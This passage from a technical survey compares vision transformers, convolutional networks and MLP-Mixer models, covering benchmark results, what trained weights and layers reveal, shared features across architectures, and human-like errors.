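The leading public image encoders are now ViTs. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, introduced one with 6.7 billion parameters and compared it with the strongest public alternatives. DINOv3 learns without labels or captions. One part of its training teaches the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image, and another has it fill in hidden patches. For the comparison, they trained linear probes on ImageNet-1k. These are some of the results:

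| Encoder | Pre-training | ImageNet | ReaL | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | labelled images (JFT) | 89.5 | 90.9 | 83.8 |
| Perception Encoder, ViT-G/14 | images and text | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-g/16 | images and text | 89.1 | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3, ViT-7B/16 | images alone | 88.4 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g/14 | images alone | 87.3 | 89.9 | 81.7 |

The ViT-22B figures come from an earlier paper with a slightly different procedure. All twelve encoders in the full comparison are ViTs.

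Fine-tuning gives higher scores than a frozen network. ViT-G/14 rose from 89.0% to 90.45% with fine-tuning, and the convolutional NFNet-F7+ reached 90.3% in the equal-compute study. Siméoni and colleagues say ImageNet accuracy has plateaued in recent years. On the cleaner ReaL labels, Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 lie within 0.1 points of each other, but they differ by up to 4.4 points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet accuracy is now a poor way to choose among the best encoders, whatever their architecture.

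Pure MLP networks are missing from this group. The best Mixer result described earlier, 87.94% after fine-tuning, is below what Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 achieve while frozen. This comparison is unfair to the architecture, because Mixer dates from 2021 and was trained on 300 million images, whereas the largest Perception Encoder processed 86 billion training samples. None of the surveys discussed here includes an MLP trained at a comparable scale, so they don't show whether one could match the top models.

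In the closest recent experiment, Song and colleagues also distilled DINOv3 into Base-size variants, designed by other groups, that keep attention but use less computation for it. These scored between 79.12% and 81.85% on ImageNet, against 82.30% for the ordinary ViT. Changing the pre-training affected accuracy more in this comparison than replacing full attention did. Among released ViTs of about the same size, the original CLIP-B/16 scored 79.33% in the same test and DINOv3-B/16 scored 83.56%.

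### One teacher for ViT and ConvNeXt

Siméoni and colleagues also used their largest ViT as a teacher for smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts. Because students from both families learn from the same teacher, comparing them avoids much of the confounding in the surveys. Every classification score in the table was measured with a frozen network on 512-pixel images. A segmentation score of 100 means perfect overlap with the correct regions, and lower depth errors are better.

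| Student | Parameters | FLOPs (billion) | ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth error, NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 79 | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 0.399 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 81 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 | 0.420 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 51.8 | 0.373 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 152 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 47.8 | 0.403 |
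| ViT-L | 300 million | 721 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 54.9 | 0.352 |

ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B have about the same number of parameters and tie on ReaL. ConvNeXt-B is slightly better on ImageNet-R and ViT-B is better on ObjectNet, but ViT-B needs 2.7 times as many FLOPs. At equal FLOPs, ConvNeXt-B scores higher than ViT-S+ by 9.4 points on ImageNet-R and 6.7 on ObjectNet. ConvNeXt-L scores higher than ViT-B on all three tests with 30% fewer FLOPs.

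The ViTs are better at segmentation at every size in the table. Even ViT-S+ beats ConvNeXt-L, with about half the arithmetic and a seventh of the parameters. This may be partly because a standard ConvNeXt shrinks a 512-pixel image to a grid of 16 by 16 locations by its last layer, while a ViT with 16-pixel patches keeps 32 by 32. ViT students may also learn better from a ViT teacher than ConvNeXt students do, as in Zhu and colleagues' distillation study. In that study, ViT was also better at segmentation, but ConvNeXt was better at estimating depth, so the depth result depends on the setup.

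The same experiment helps separate the effects of training and architecture on robustness. Siméoni and colleagues compared their distilled ConvNeXt-B with the original, which was trained on ImageNet labels. At 256 pixels, the original scored 57.3% on ImageNet-R and the distilled version scored 77.2%. The new training method thus added about 20 points with the same architecture, while switching from ConvNeXt-B to ViT-B under the same teacher changed the score by 1.5 points. A survey that compared the original ConvNeXt-B with the DINOv3 ViT-B would show a large ViT lead on ImageNet-R, nearly all of it due to training.

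### Encoders for vision-language models

Many image encoders are now used in vision-language models. The encoder turns a picture into tokens, a small network called a connector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model answers questions about the picture. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) reports that most of these systems use ViTs or other transformers as encoders.

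They tested whether that choice is justified by swapping encoders while keeping the language model, the 665,000 training examples and the rest of the setup fixed. Every encoder was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k at 224 pixels, stayed frozen and supplied 196 tokens. One alternative, MaxViT, combines convolution with attention. Another, VMamba, is a state-space model that scans the grid of patches in four directions and carries a running summary from one patch to the next.

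| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | Answering questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | 78.8 | 57.25 | 17.82 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 81.1 | 57.17 | 13.92 |
| MaxViT-T | 31 million | 83.41 | 58.75 | 15.79 |
| MaxViT-L | 212 million | 84.93 | 57.30 | 10.81 |
| VMamba-T | 30 million | 82.6 | 62.07 | 39.20 |
| VMamba-B | 80 million | 83.9 | 61.38 | 27.89 |

VMamba-T was well ahead of the ViTs and MaxViTs, especially at finding the object that a phrase describes. MaxViT-L has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table but the worst score for locating objects. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that large classifiers learn to keep the information that identifies the main object and discard information about where things are. They think VMamba loses less of this spatial information because every layer passes information along the rows and columns of the image.

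These results are good evidence that ViT's popularity isn't due to its being the best encoder under matched ImageNet training. They are weak evidence about convolution, because the matched test included no pure CNN or MLP, and MaxViT's convolutions didn't obviously improve its ability to locate objects. The results also come from a single random seed and are sensitive to the connector. A large ViT that had also been trained on object detection scored 13.05 at locating objects with the standard two-layer connector and 44.58 with three layers. With the larger connector, the best detection-trained ViT came within 0.1 points of the best VMamba on the overall average, though it had 662 million parameters to VMamba's 30 million.

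### Why ViT became the usual choice

Even if CNNs can match ViTs in classification, almost none of the leading encoders are CNNs, partly because ViTs are more convenient. A ViT outputs a list of tokens, which is the kind of input a language model takes, so the same components can process pictures and text. A CNN's grid can also be unrolled into tokens, as the experiments with MaxViT show, but designers have to decide which layer to take it from.

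Patches also suit masked pre-training, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. With a ViT, the training program can save computation by leaving out the tokens of the hidden patches. A CNN's filters slide over a complete grid, so removing scattered patches is more awkward. Siméoni and colleagues credit the flexibility of ViT's patches for much of the interest in this kind of training, and their DINOv3 model uses a version of it.

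CNNs also have practical advantages. Siméoni and colleagues released their ConvNeXt students for devices with little computing power, because many chips run convolutions efficiently. Engineers also have more experience quantizing CNNs (storing their numbers with fewer bits), and transformers often lose accuracy when quantized.

Popularity also affects which comparisons are possible. When Vishniakov and colleagues looked for their CLIP pair, the public collection OpenCLIP had only a few ConvNeXts, and most of those had no ViT counterpart with similar accuracy, data and size. They therefore used models trained on 400 million image-text pairs, although stronger ViTs trained on larger datasets were available. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla similarly could find no comparable state-space models trained with captions or by self-supervision.

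## What the trained weights and layers show

ViT, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP could learn to process an image as a CNN does, mixing mostly neighbouring patches and applying the same weights at every position, but their design does not require it. Researchers have therefore looked for locality and weight sharing in the trained networks.

### Position embeddings and attention distance in ViT

At the start of training, ViT's position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the embeddings of a trained ViT-L/32 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Patches that were near each other, or in the same row or column, had similar embeddings, so the trained embeddings reflected the two-dimensional layout of the image. The pattern varied with the training settings.

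They also measured each head's attention distance, which is the average distance from a patch to all the others, weighted by the attention weights. With 16-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, a head that spread its weight evenly over a patch and its eight neighbours would have an attention distance of 17 pixels, and one that weighted all 196 patches equally would average about 116.

In the lowest layers of ViT, some heads attend only to nearby patches, while others already attend to most of the image. Attention distance grows with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attend widely. The local heads are less pronounced in hybrids, where a ResNet processes the image first. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that local heads serve the same function as a CNN's early layers. The hybrids are good evidence for this, because their convolutions already serve that function. Still,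 a local head need not compute a convolution, because its attention weights change with the content of the image.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mix of local and global heads in ViTs trained on JFT-300M. When they trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-1k alone, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and both networks were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn local attention from ImageNet-1k.

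Raghu and colleagues link local attention to accuracy, partly because ViT-B/32 performs about as well with either dataset. In the original ViT results, however, ViT-B/32 gained about seven points from JFT-300M, which is less than ViT-L/16 gained but not negligible. With only three networks, it is hard to tell whether missing local attention lowers accuracy or whether training a large network on too few images causes both.

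### Mixing matrices in ResMLP and Mixer

Each row of ResMLP's matrix A contains the 196 weights used to combine all the patches into the output for one patch. Touvron and colleagues displayed each row as a 14-by-14 picture. In the early layers of ResMLP-S24, the large weights cluster around that row's patch, and the pictures for different patches look like shifted copies of each other. These layers have therefore learned locality and weight sharing, which make them close to a convolution.

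Other layers fit the description less well. In many, the large weights also extend along the patch's row and column, and some long-range links appear as early as the second layer. The last seven of the 24 layers have one large weight on the patch itself and small weights spread across the rest of the image. The residual connection already carries the patch's own value forward, so these layers may mainly add a rough summary of the whole image to each patch.

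Touvron and colleagues also counted the weights smaller than 5% of the largest one in their matrix. The patch-mixing matrices had more of them than the channel-mixing ones, which they take as a sign of sparsity. That interpretation may be wrong in the late layers. If all 195 other weights were 4% of the large one, they would all count as negligible, though together they would total 7.8 times the large weight. Distilling ResMLP-S12 from a CNN left its sparsity about the same.

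The published pictures show only the 36 central patches, and Touvron and colleagues report no measure of how closely the shifted copies match. Replacing the matrices with depth-wise convolutions barely changed ResMLP's accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the trained matrices work like convolutions.

In Mixer-B/16, each token-mixing MLP has 384 hidden units, and each unit has one weight for every patch. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted these weights for a network trained on JFT-300M. Some early units respond to patterns that span the whole image and others to smaller regions, while the weights in deeper layers have no clear structure. Many units come in pairs of opposite phase, so one unit's weights are positive where the other's are negative. CNNs learn such pairs too. A likely reason is that GELU removes most of a negative response, so a unit that detects "bright on the left, dark on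 the right" passes on little about the reverse pattern, and a second unit is needed to detect it. In the plots, each unit appears next to its closest inverse, which makes the pairs easy to see but doesn't show how many there are.

Units in Mixer's early layers look less like convolutional filters than rows in ResMLP's early layers do. But the pictures of Mixer's weights show only W1, which maps the patches to hidden units. W2 maps those units back to patches, so a layer as a whole could be more local than its individual units.

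The pictures also depend on patch size and how the network was trained, so one network's weights are weak evidence of what its architecture tends to learn. Heavy augmentation strongly changed the units of the Mixers trained on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k. With 32-pixel patches, the first layer (the patch embedding) learned smooth, striped filters like those in the first layer of many CNNs, while with 16-pixel patches most of its filters had no clear structure.

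### Training on shuffled images

In the shuffling test described earlier, Tolstikhin and colleagues found that reordering the patches and the pixels within them did not affect Mixer's accuracy. Shuffling all the pixels across the image lowered accuracy by about 45% for Mixer and about 75% for ResNet-50.

The first result follows from Mixer's equations. Let X be the table of patches and P a matrix that reorders its rows. If the token-mixing weights W1 and W2 become W1 Pᵀ and P W2, then

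```
P X + P W2 GELU(W1 Pᵀ P LN(X)) = P (X + W2 GELU(W1 LN(X)))
```

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The output is the old output in the new order. Layer normalization and channel mixing treat each patch separately, so the new order passes through them unchanged, and the average at the end is the same in any order. Reordering the rows of the patch embedding E in the same way cancels the shuffle within patches.

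Every Mixer trained on ordinary images therefore has an equally accurate counterpart for the shuffled images. Training reaches it just as easily, because the random starting weights are equally likely in any order. Adam preserves this symmetry under reordering, although it breaks the symmetry under rotation.

Such renumbering cannot undo the second shuffle. Each new patch contains 256 pixels from all over the image, with an average of 1.3 from any one original patch. The embedding applies the same weights to all 196 new patches, but the pixels in each come from a different set of places. ResNet-50 loses more accuracy because its small filters combine neighbouring pixels in every stage, and the neighbours are now unrelated.

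In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) examined what training adds to ViT's built-in assumptions, which the shuffling test leaves open. They cut the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-100 into squares, rearranged the squares in the same way in every image, and trained two CNNs and a ViT with 2×2-pixel patches on the results. The ViT's accuracy was the same for every size of square, while the CNNs did badly when the squares were small.

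The position embeddings of the ViT trained on shuffled images showed no local pattern. When Jelassi and colleagues reversed the shuffling, patches that had been neighbours in the original photographs had similar embeddings. This is the clearest evidence that ViT learns locality from the images, because its design didn't favour the original neighbours and the shuffling had separated them.

### When training provably finds the structure

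Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a simplified ViT learns such groups of patches. In their setting, the patches divide into fixed groups of C, and the patches in a group need not be neighbours. The network has learned "patch association" if, for every patch, the C position embeddings that have the largest dot products with that patch's position embedding are exactly those of its group.

Jelassi and colleagues used artificial images labelled +1 or −1. In each image, every patch in one randomly chosen group contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label. A few patches in the other groups contain the pattern with a random sign, and all patches contain noise. With groups of four, for example, one group in an image labelled +1 has the signs + + + +, and the other groups have stray plus and minus signs. The stray signs outnumber those in the chosen group, so adding up the evidence from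 all patches often gives the wrong answer. They proved that any classifier that adds up the evidence this way errs on at least an eighth of the images.

A one-layer transformer can provably solve the task almost always without patch association, with embeddings that match none of the groups. Gradient descent nevertheless finds the groups. In the idealized version of the proof, the network first learns the pattern. It is then only adding up evidence, which isn't enough, so the attention weights begin to change, and those within a group grow much faster than those between groups. Once the network has learned the groups, it can adapt to a new pattern with very few examples. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the logarithm of the patch count, while a method that doesn't know the groups needs a power of the patch count itself.

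The theorem covers a model with one layer and one head, whose attention weights depend only on position. In that respect the model is closer to ResMLP than to ViT. Jelassi and colleagues tested position-only attention in a full-depth ViT-Tiny on ImageNet, where it reached 68.9% accuracy. Ordinary attention, whose weights also respond to the content of the image, reached 71.9%.

They also found a case in which ViT does not learn the groups, using patches of pure random noise and labels from a small convolutional network. A one-layer ViT classified new images well, but its position embeddings looked random. High accuracy on a task with convolutional structure therefore does not prove that a network has learned that structure.

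### Comparing layers with centered kernel alignment

Weight pictures can't be compared directly between ViT and ResNet, because the two have different kinds of weights. Raghu and colleagues instead compared what the layers output for the same images, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the outputs of two layers for m images, with one row per image. Then

```
K = X Xᵀ        K' = H K H        H = I - (1/m) 1 1ᵀ
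L = Y Yᵀ        L' = H L H

HSIC(K, L) = (sum of the products of matching entries of K' and L') / (m - 1)²
CKA(K, L)  = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))
```

Each entry of K measures how similar two images are in the first layer, and L does the same for the second. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages. CKA is close to 1 when the same pairs of images are similar in both layers. Renumbering the channels, rotating the outputs or multiplying them all by a constant does not change the score. The two layers can have different numbers of channels.

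Suppose one layer has a single channel that outputs 1 for a dog, 1 for a wolf and −2 for a car, so it separates animals from vehicles. A second layer's only channel outputs 2, −1 and −1, which separates the dog from the other two. The CKA between the layers is 3² / (6 × 6) = 0.25. If the second layer output −10, −10 and 20 instead, the CKA would be 1.

Raghu and colleagues compared four ViTs and two ResNets, mostly trained on JFT-300M. They found that:

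- ViT's lower and higher layers resemble each other much more than ResNet's do. ResNet's layers fall into distinct stages.
- The lower half of ResNet's layers is similar to about the lowest quarter of ViT's, and the upper half to roughly the next third. The last third of ViT's layers is less similar to any part of ResNet, probably because those layers mainly update the class token.
- Early ResNet layers are most similar to the local heads in ViT's first layer. The similarity falls steadily as heads with longer attention distances come in.

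The last result is the most direct sign that ViT learns some of the same features as a CNN. It also shows that ViT learns different features alongside them from the start, through its global heads.

Residual connections help explain why ViT's layers are so alike. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the residual connections in one block, and the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. Removing the connections from a block in the middle of the network lowered accuracy by 4%.

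Attention seems to matter less for this similarity than the network's layout does. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) computed CKA for Swin and PiT, two attention networks that shrink the grid in stages as ResNet does, and found distinct blocks of similar layers like ResNet's. In preliminary tests, Raghu and colleagues found that Mixer, which has no attention but keeps the same grid throughout, behaves more like ViT than like ResNet overall. At every model size, though, Mixer's layers form two distinct blocks, a small one at the start and a larger one after it.

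In ViT's last layer, most tokens still resemble the input patch at their own location, while ResNet's outputs are much less tied to location. This difference comes partly from how the networks produce their final vector. ViT uses a class token, while ResNet averages its outputs across locations. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT that averages its tokens instead, much of the link to location disappeared.

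ViTs trained on 3% of JFT-300M, or about 9 million images, already had lower layers very similar to those of a ViT trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed far more data to reach that similarity, especially in ViT-L/16. So if ViT-L/16 needs more images than ImageNet-1k provides to learn local attention, it may not need many times more.

CKA can overstate how similar two layers are, because its formula gives most weight to the directions in which the outputs vary most. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 10, and each has ten further directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. Half of the variation in each layer is then unshared, yet their CKA is 100 / (100 + 10), or 0.91. A few unusual images with very large outputs in both layers can raise the score in the same way. CKA can also understate similarity, because stretching one direction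 changes the score even though a linear classifier could still extract the same information.

Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that CKA reduces a comparison to one number and that finer methods might reveal more. A high score doesn't show that the two networks use the shared features to choose a label. The experiment in which they removed residual connections is stronger evidence than the similarity maps because they changed the network and measured the effect.

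### Smooth and fine detail

Park and Kim compared how attention and convolution treat detail. Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are rapid ones, such as fur or sharp edges. Attention computes weighted averages with positive weights, so it should smooth out rapid changes. If a row of values reads 0 1 0 1 0 1, averaging each value with its two neighbours shrinks the difference between adjacent values from 1 to 1/3. A convolution can have negative weights, and the filter −1 2 −1 turns the same row into alternating values of −2 and 2, increasing the difference to 4.

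In a ViT trained on ImageNet, attention layers almost always reduced high frequencies in the network's feature maps, except in the earliest part of the network, where they increased them as convolutions do. This fits the finding that ViT's convolution-like heads are in its early layers. The MLPs between the attention layers increased high frequencies, and ResNet also tended to amplify them.

Trained attention layers usually smooth their input. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) makes a stronger theoretical claim, that an attention block as a whole can act only as a low-pass filter, which favours gradual changes. Taken literally, this can't be right for every choice of weights. In the construction by Cordonnier and colleagues, one head can select the right neighbour and another the left. If their value matrices have opposite signs, the layer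 subtracts one neighbour from the other and so detects edges.

The difference also affects accuracy. When Park and Kim added random noise to test images, ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) similarly reports that removing high frequencies reduced accuracy more for CNNs than for ViTs. Park and Kim infer that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture. This does not always hold, since the largest CLIP-trained ConvNeXt relied on shape more than its ViT counterpart.

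Park and Kim also tested whether ViT benefits from attending to the whole image by restricting each patch's attention to a window around it. On CIFAR-100, windows of 5 by 5 patches gave better results than attention over the full 8-by-8 grid, on both training and test images. When Park and Kim trained ViT on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, its loss on the training images rose along with its test error. With strong augmentation, ViT had difficulty with small datasets because it failed to fit even the training images well, not because it overfit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did see overfitting on small subsets of JFT-300M, but they had added no extra regularization.

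Park and Kim conclude that attention helps because its weights depend on the image, not because it reaches distant patches. The window experiment supports the point about distance for small images. As evidence that image-dependent weights help, they cite Mixer, which uses the same weights for every image and is less accurate than ViT. However, that gap shrinks to 0.33 points between the Huge models trained on JFT-300M.

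## Whether different architectures share features and errors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. They define a feature as a neuron (one channel of a layer) or a combination of neurons that responds to a recognizable property of the image, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. If universality holds for every architecture, ViT and MLP-Mixer detect much the same things as a CNN, and researchers could catalogue visual features once instead of separately for each network.

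Olah and colleagues' best-studied example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, a CNN. Each neuron in the family responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together the neurons cover every orientation. In one of seven tests of this, the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. A less obvious family responds to fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

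Olah and colleagues found both families in four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet-50), but they call this evidence anecdotal. They also note that two features can be correlated without being the same. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. A proper test would require finding the same features in many networks and then checking that similar weights produce them. All four networks are also CNNs, so they may have learned curve detectors either because photographs contain curves or because sliding filters make such detectors easy to learn.

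### Features inside ViTs

Single neurons are awkward to compare because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting vision transformers* describes ViT's neurons as even more mixed. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's output x as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list:

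```
z  = TopK(W_enc (x - b))
x' = W_dec z + b
```

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x' as close to x as possible, and each entry of z becomes a candidate feature.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on sparse autoencoders for every layer of three ViTs: one trained on labels, one with CLIP and one with DINOv2. The researchers annotated about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly detect colours and lines, and later ones detect parts of objects and whole objects, as in CNNs. The second layer of the label-trained ViT contains curve detectors. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles, as in InceptionV1. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need sliding filters to learn curve detectors.

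Other features reflect ViT's design. One early feature detects L-shaped corners but misses them when a patch border cuts through them. Some features respond to a single row, column or patch of the image, which the researchers trace to the position embeddings.

The comparison with CNNs relies on published descriptions of CNN features, so it doesn't show how many of the 6,600 features have a counterpart in a CNN. Counting them would be difficult because the features depend partly on the autoencoder. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) warn that the features can change from one run to the next, and that an autoencoder may split one feature into several or mix several into one.

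Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one list of features for several networks at once, so they did not have to match separate lists. Each network has its own encoder and decoder. Each training step encodes the output of one randomly chosen network and uses the resulting code to reconstruct the outputs of all the networks. The shared features ranged from colours and simple shapes to object parts and groups of objects, but DINOv2 also had features of its own.

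The three networks that Thasarathan and colleagues compared (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels) are all ViTs, although the researchers describe these features as shared across architectures. Their results are evidence that ViTs trained in different ways can share features, but they don't show whether a CNN or an MLP network would share them too. The method could include either, since it needs only the networks' outputs for the same images.

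### Recurring dimensions in 162 networks

The broadest comparison is by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They took 162 networks, which they classed as 99 CNNs, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids, and gave each the same 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. For each network they recorded the output z of the layer just before the final one and computed how similar every pair of images was:

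```
S[i,j] = exp(-|z_i - z_j|² / 2σ²)
S ≈ W Wᵀ        with no negative entries in W
```

The matrix W has one row per image and 50 columns, called dimensions. A dimension might have large values for all the animal images and values near zero for the rest. Because the rows correspond to the same images for every network, a dimension from a CNN can be compared directly with one from a Mixer, even if the two layers have different numbers of channels.

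Mahner and colleagues compared two networks by pairing their dimensions one to one to maximize the total agreement, measured as squared cosine similarity. For example, if a dimension in a CNN has the values 1, 1 and 0 for a dog, a wolf and a car, and its partner in a Mixer has 1, 0 and 0, their agreement is 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5. The researchers then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the images, and rescaled the result. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks.

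The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the factorization of a single network from different random starts gave a median agreement of 0.84, which is a practical ceiling for the scores. The most universal dimension reached only 64% of that ceiling. Most networks had both widely shared and highly specific dimensions. The ranking of networks stayed much the same with photographs of cluttered scenes (a rank correlation of 0.81), so it does not depend heavily on the choice of images.

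People looked at the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions to find out what the dimensions represent. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by meaning, either alone or together with appearance, and only 4% had no recognizable theme. Of the least universal, 78% had no recognizable theme, and the rest tended to reflect appearance, such as colour or texture.

This agreement on object categories is partly expected, because the second-to-last layer has to separate classes and many of the networks learned from the same ImageNet labels. But the more universal dimensions were also more interpretable at three earlier depths, where they were less related to meaning.

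Findings differ on whether networks rely most on the dimensions they share. Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarity matrix about as much as removing a universal one. Thasarathan and colleagues found a strong correlation between a feature's universality and its importance. Their training method may contribute to that correlation, because it rewards features that help reconstruct all three networks.

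### How much architecture matters

Mahner and colleagues then averaged each network's 50 scores and compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The p-values below are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| What varies | Networks compared | Variation explained | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained on ImageNet-1k labels | 7% | 0.33 |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s | 60% | under 0.001 |
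| Images alone, images with text, or both | 9 ViTs | 38% | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | 12 | – | over 0.99 |

Architecture had no significant effect on universality, but the training task did. Among ResNet-50s trained on the same images, those that learned to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that learned to remove noise or find edges. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice, whether architecture, objective or data, accounts for universality.

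The architecture result is weaker than it sounds. The 95% interval for the share of variation that architecture explains runs from below zero to 29%, so a sizeable effect remains possible. Without the correction, p would be about 0.065. The comparison included 34 CNNs and 21 transformers but only six MLP networks, two MLP-Mixers and four ResMLPs. The classes also overlap, because the list of CNNs includes gMLP and a gated relative of Mixer, and the list of transformers includes PoolFormer, which has no attention.

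A larger problem is that CNNs and Mixers could have similar average scores without having the same dimensions. Each network's score averages its agreement with all 161 others, most of which are CNNs. If networks of the same class agreed at 0.25 and networks of different classes at 0.20, the average CNN would score 0.23 and the average Mixer 0.20, a gap that might well be too small to establish with only six Mixers. If different classes shared nothing, Mixers would score about 0.01 and CNNs about 0.15, a gap that would have been hard to miss. The results are therefore evidence against complete separation but not against moderate differences.

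A direct test would compare the agreement between CNNs and Mixers with the agreement among CNNs. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 networks, so other researchers could run this test without training anything.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Mahner and colleagues summarize it, the hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, despite differences in architecture, objective and training data. It also covers networks that handle different kinds of data, such as images and text. On this view, a ViT and a CNN should become more alike as they get larger because both are learning about the same world.

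In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić dispute how far this goes. According to Mahner and colleagues, the three argue that a network's width and depth can inflate the usual measures of similarity, and that networks mainly share local neighbourhood structure. For example, two networks may both place beagles nearest to basset hounds, but one may place dogs as a group closer to horses and the other may place them closer to sofas.

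Width alone can raise CKA, the measure used earlier to compare the layers of ViT and ResNet. If two layers each have p channels and output unrelated random numbers for n images, the plain form of CKA is about p / (p + n). With 100 images, it is 0.5 for 100 channels and 0.99 for 10,000. The score rises because all images are almost equally dissimilar in a very wide random layer, so any two such layers have nearly the same pattern of similarities between images. A rise in similarity with network size is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless the measure corrects for chance.

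Mahner and colleagues do correct for chance, and they found almost no correlation between a network's universality and its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). This fits poorly with the hypothesis that networks converge as they grow, but doesn't directly refute it. The hypothesis predicts that large networks resemble one another, whereas the universality score compares each network with all the others, including small ones.

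The disagreement matters less for comparing ViTs and CNNs than it might seem, because both sides accept that networks share some structure. To give an image the same label, two networks may only need to agree on its nearest neighbours.

### Whether they make the same mistakes

Networks with different features could still behave alike, so researchers also compare their errors. Two classifiers that are both 80% accurate may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Simply counting how often they are both right or both wrong is misleading, because two accurate classifiers will agree often by chance. Error consistency corrects for this with Cohen's kappa:

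```
c_exp = p1 p2 + (1 - p1)(1 - p2)
κ     = (c_obs - c_exp) / (1 - c_exp)
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, and c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a network labels 70 correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the images. If they are both right on 62 images and both wrong on 12, they agree on 74%, and κ is 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on the same images.

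Kappa ignores which wrong label each one gives. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, added two measures based on the distribution of errors over 16 everyday categories. With p and q as the two distributions, m as their average and D(p, m) = Σ p log(p/m), the Jensen-Shannon distance is

```
JS(p, q) = √( (D(p, m) + D(q, m)) / 2 )
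```

The class-wise version counts how often each true category is misclassified, and the inter-class version counts how often each of the 240 possible confusions occurs, such as a car taken for a truck. Suppose a person and a network make errors only on cars. Their class-wise distance is then 0. But if the person mistakes the car for a truck three times out of four and for a dog once, and the network mistakes it for a dog three times and for a truck once, their inter-class distance is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 (with logarithms to base 2).

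Tuli and colleagues used pictures with conflicting shape and texture to compare people with four ViTs and a BiT ResNet-50, with all five models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The ViTs' errors were closer to people's by kappa and the class-wise distance, but the ResNet's were closer by the inter-class distance. ViTs may therefore fail on more of the same categories as people do but mistake them for different things. The study included only one CNN, and the two Large ViTs are many times its size, so it can't separate the effect of attention from that of scale.

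The ViTs also relied more on shape, as people do. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), CNNs that relied more on shape also made more human-like errors on such pictures. Across four CNNs, shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%, and error consistency with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195.

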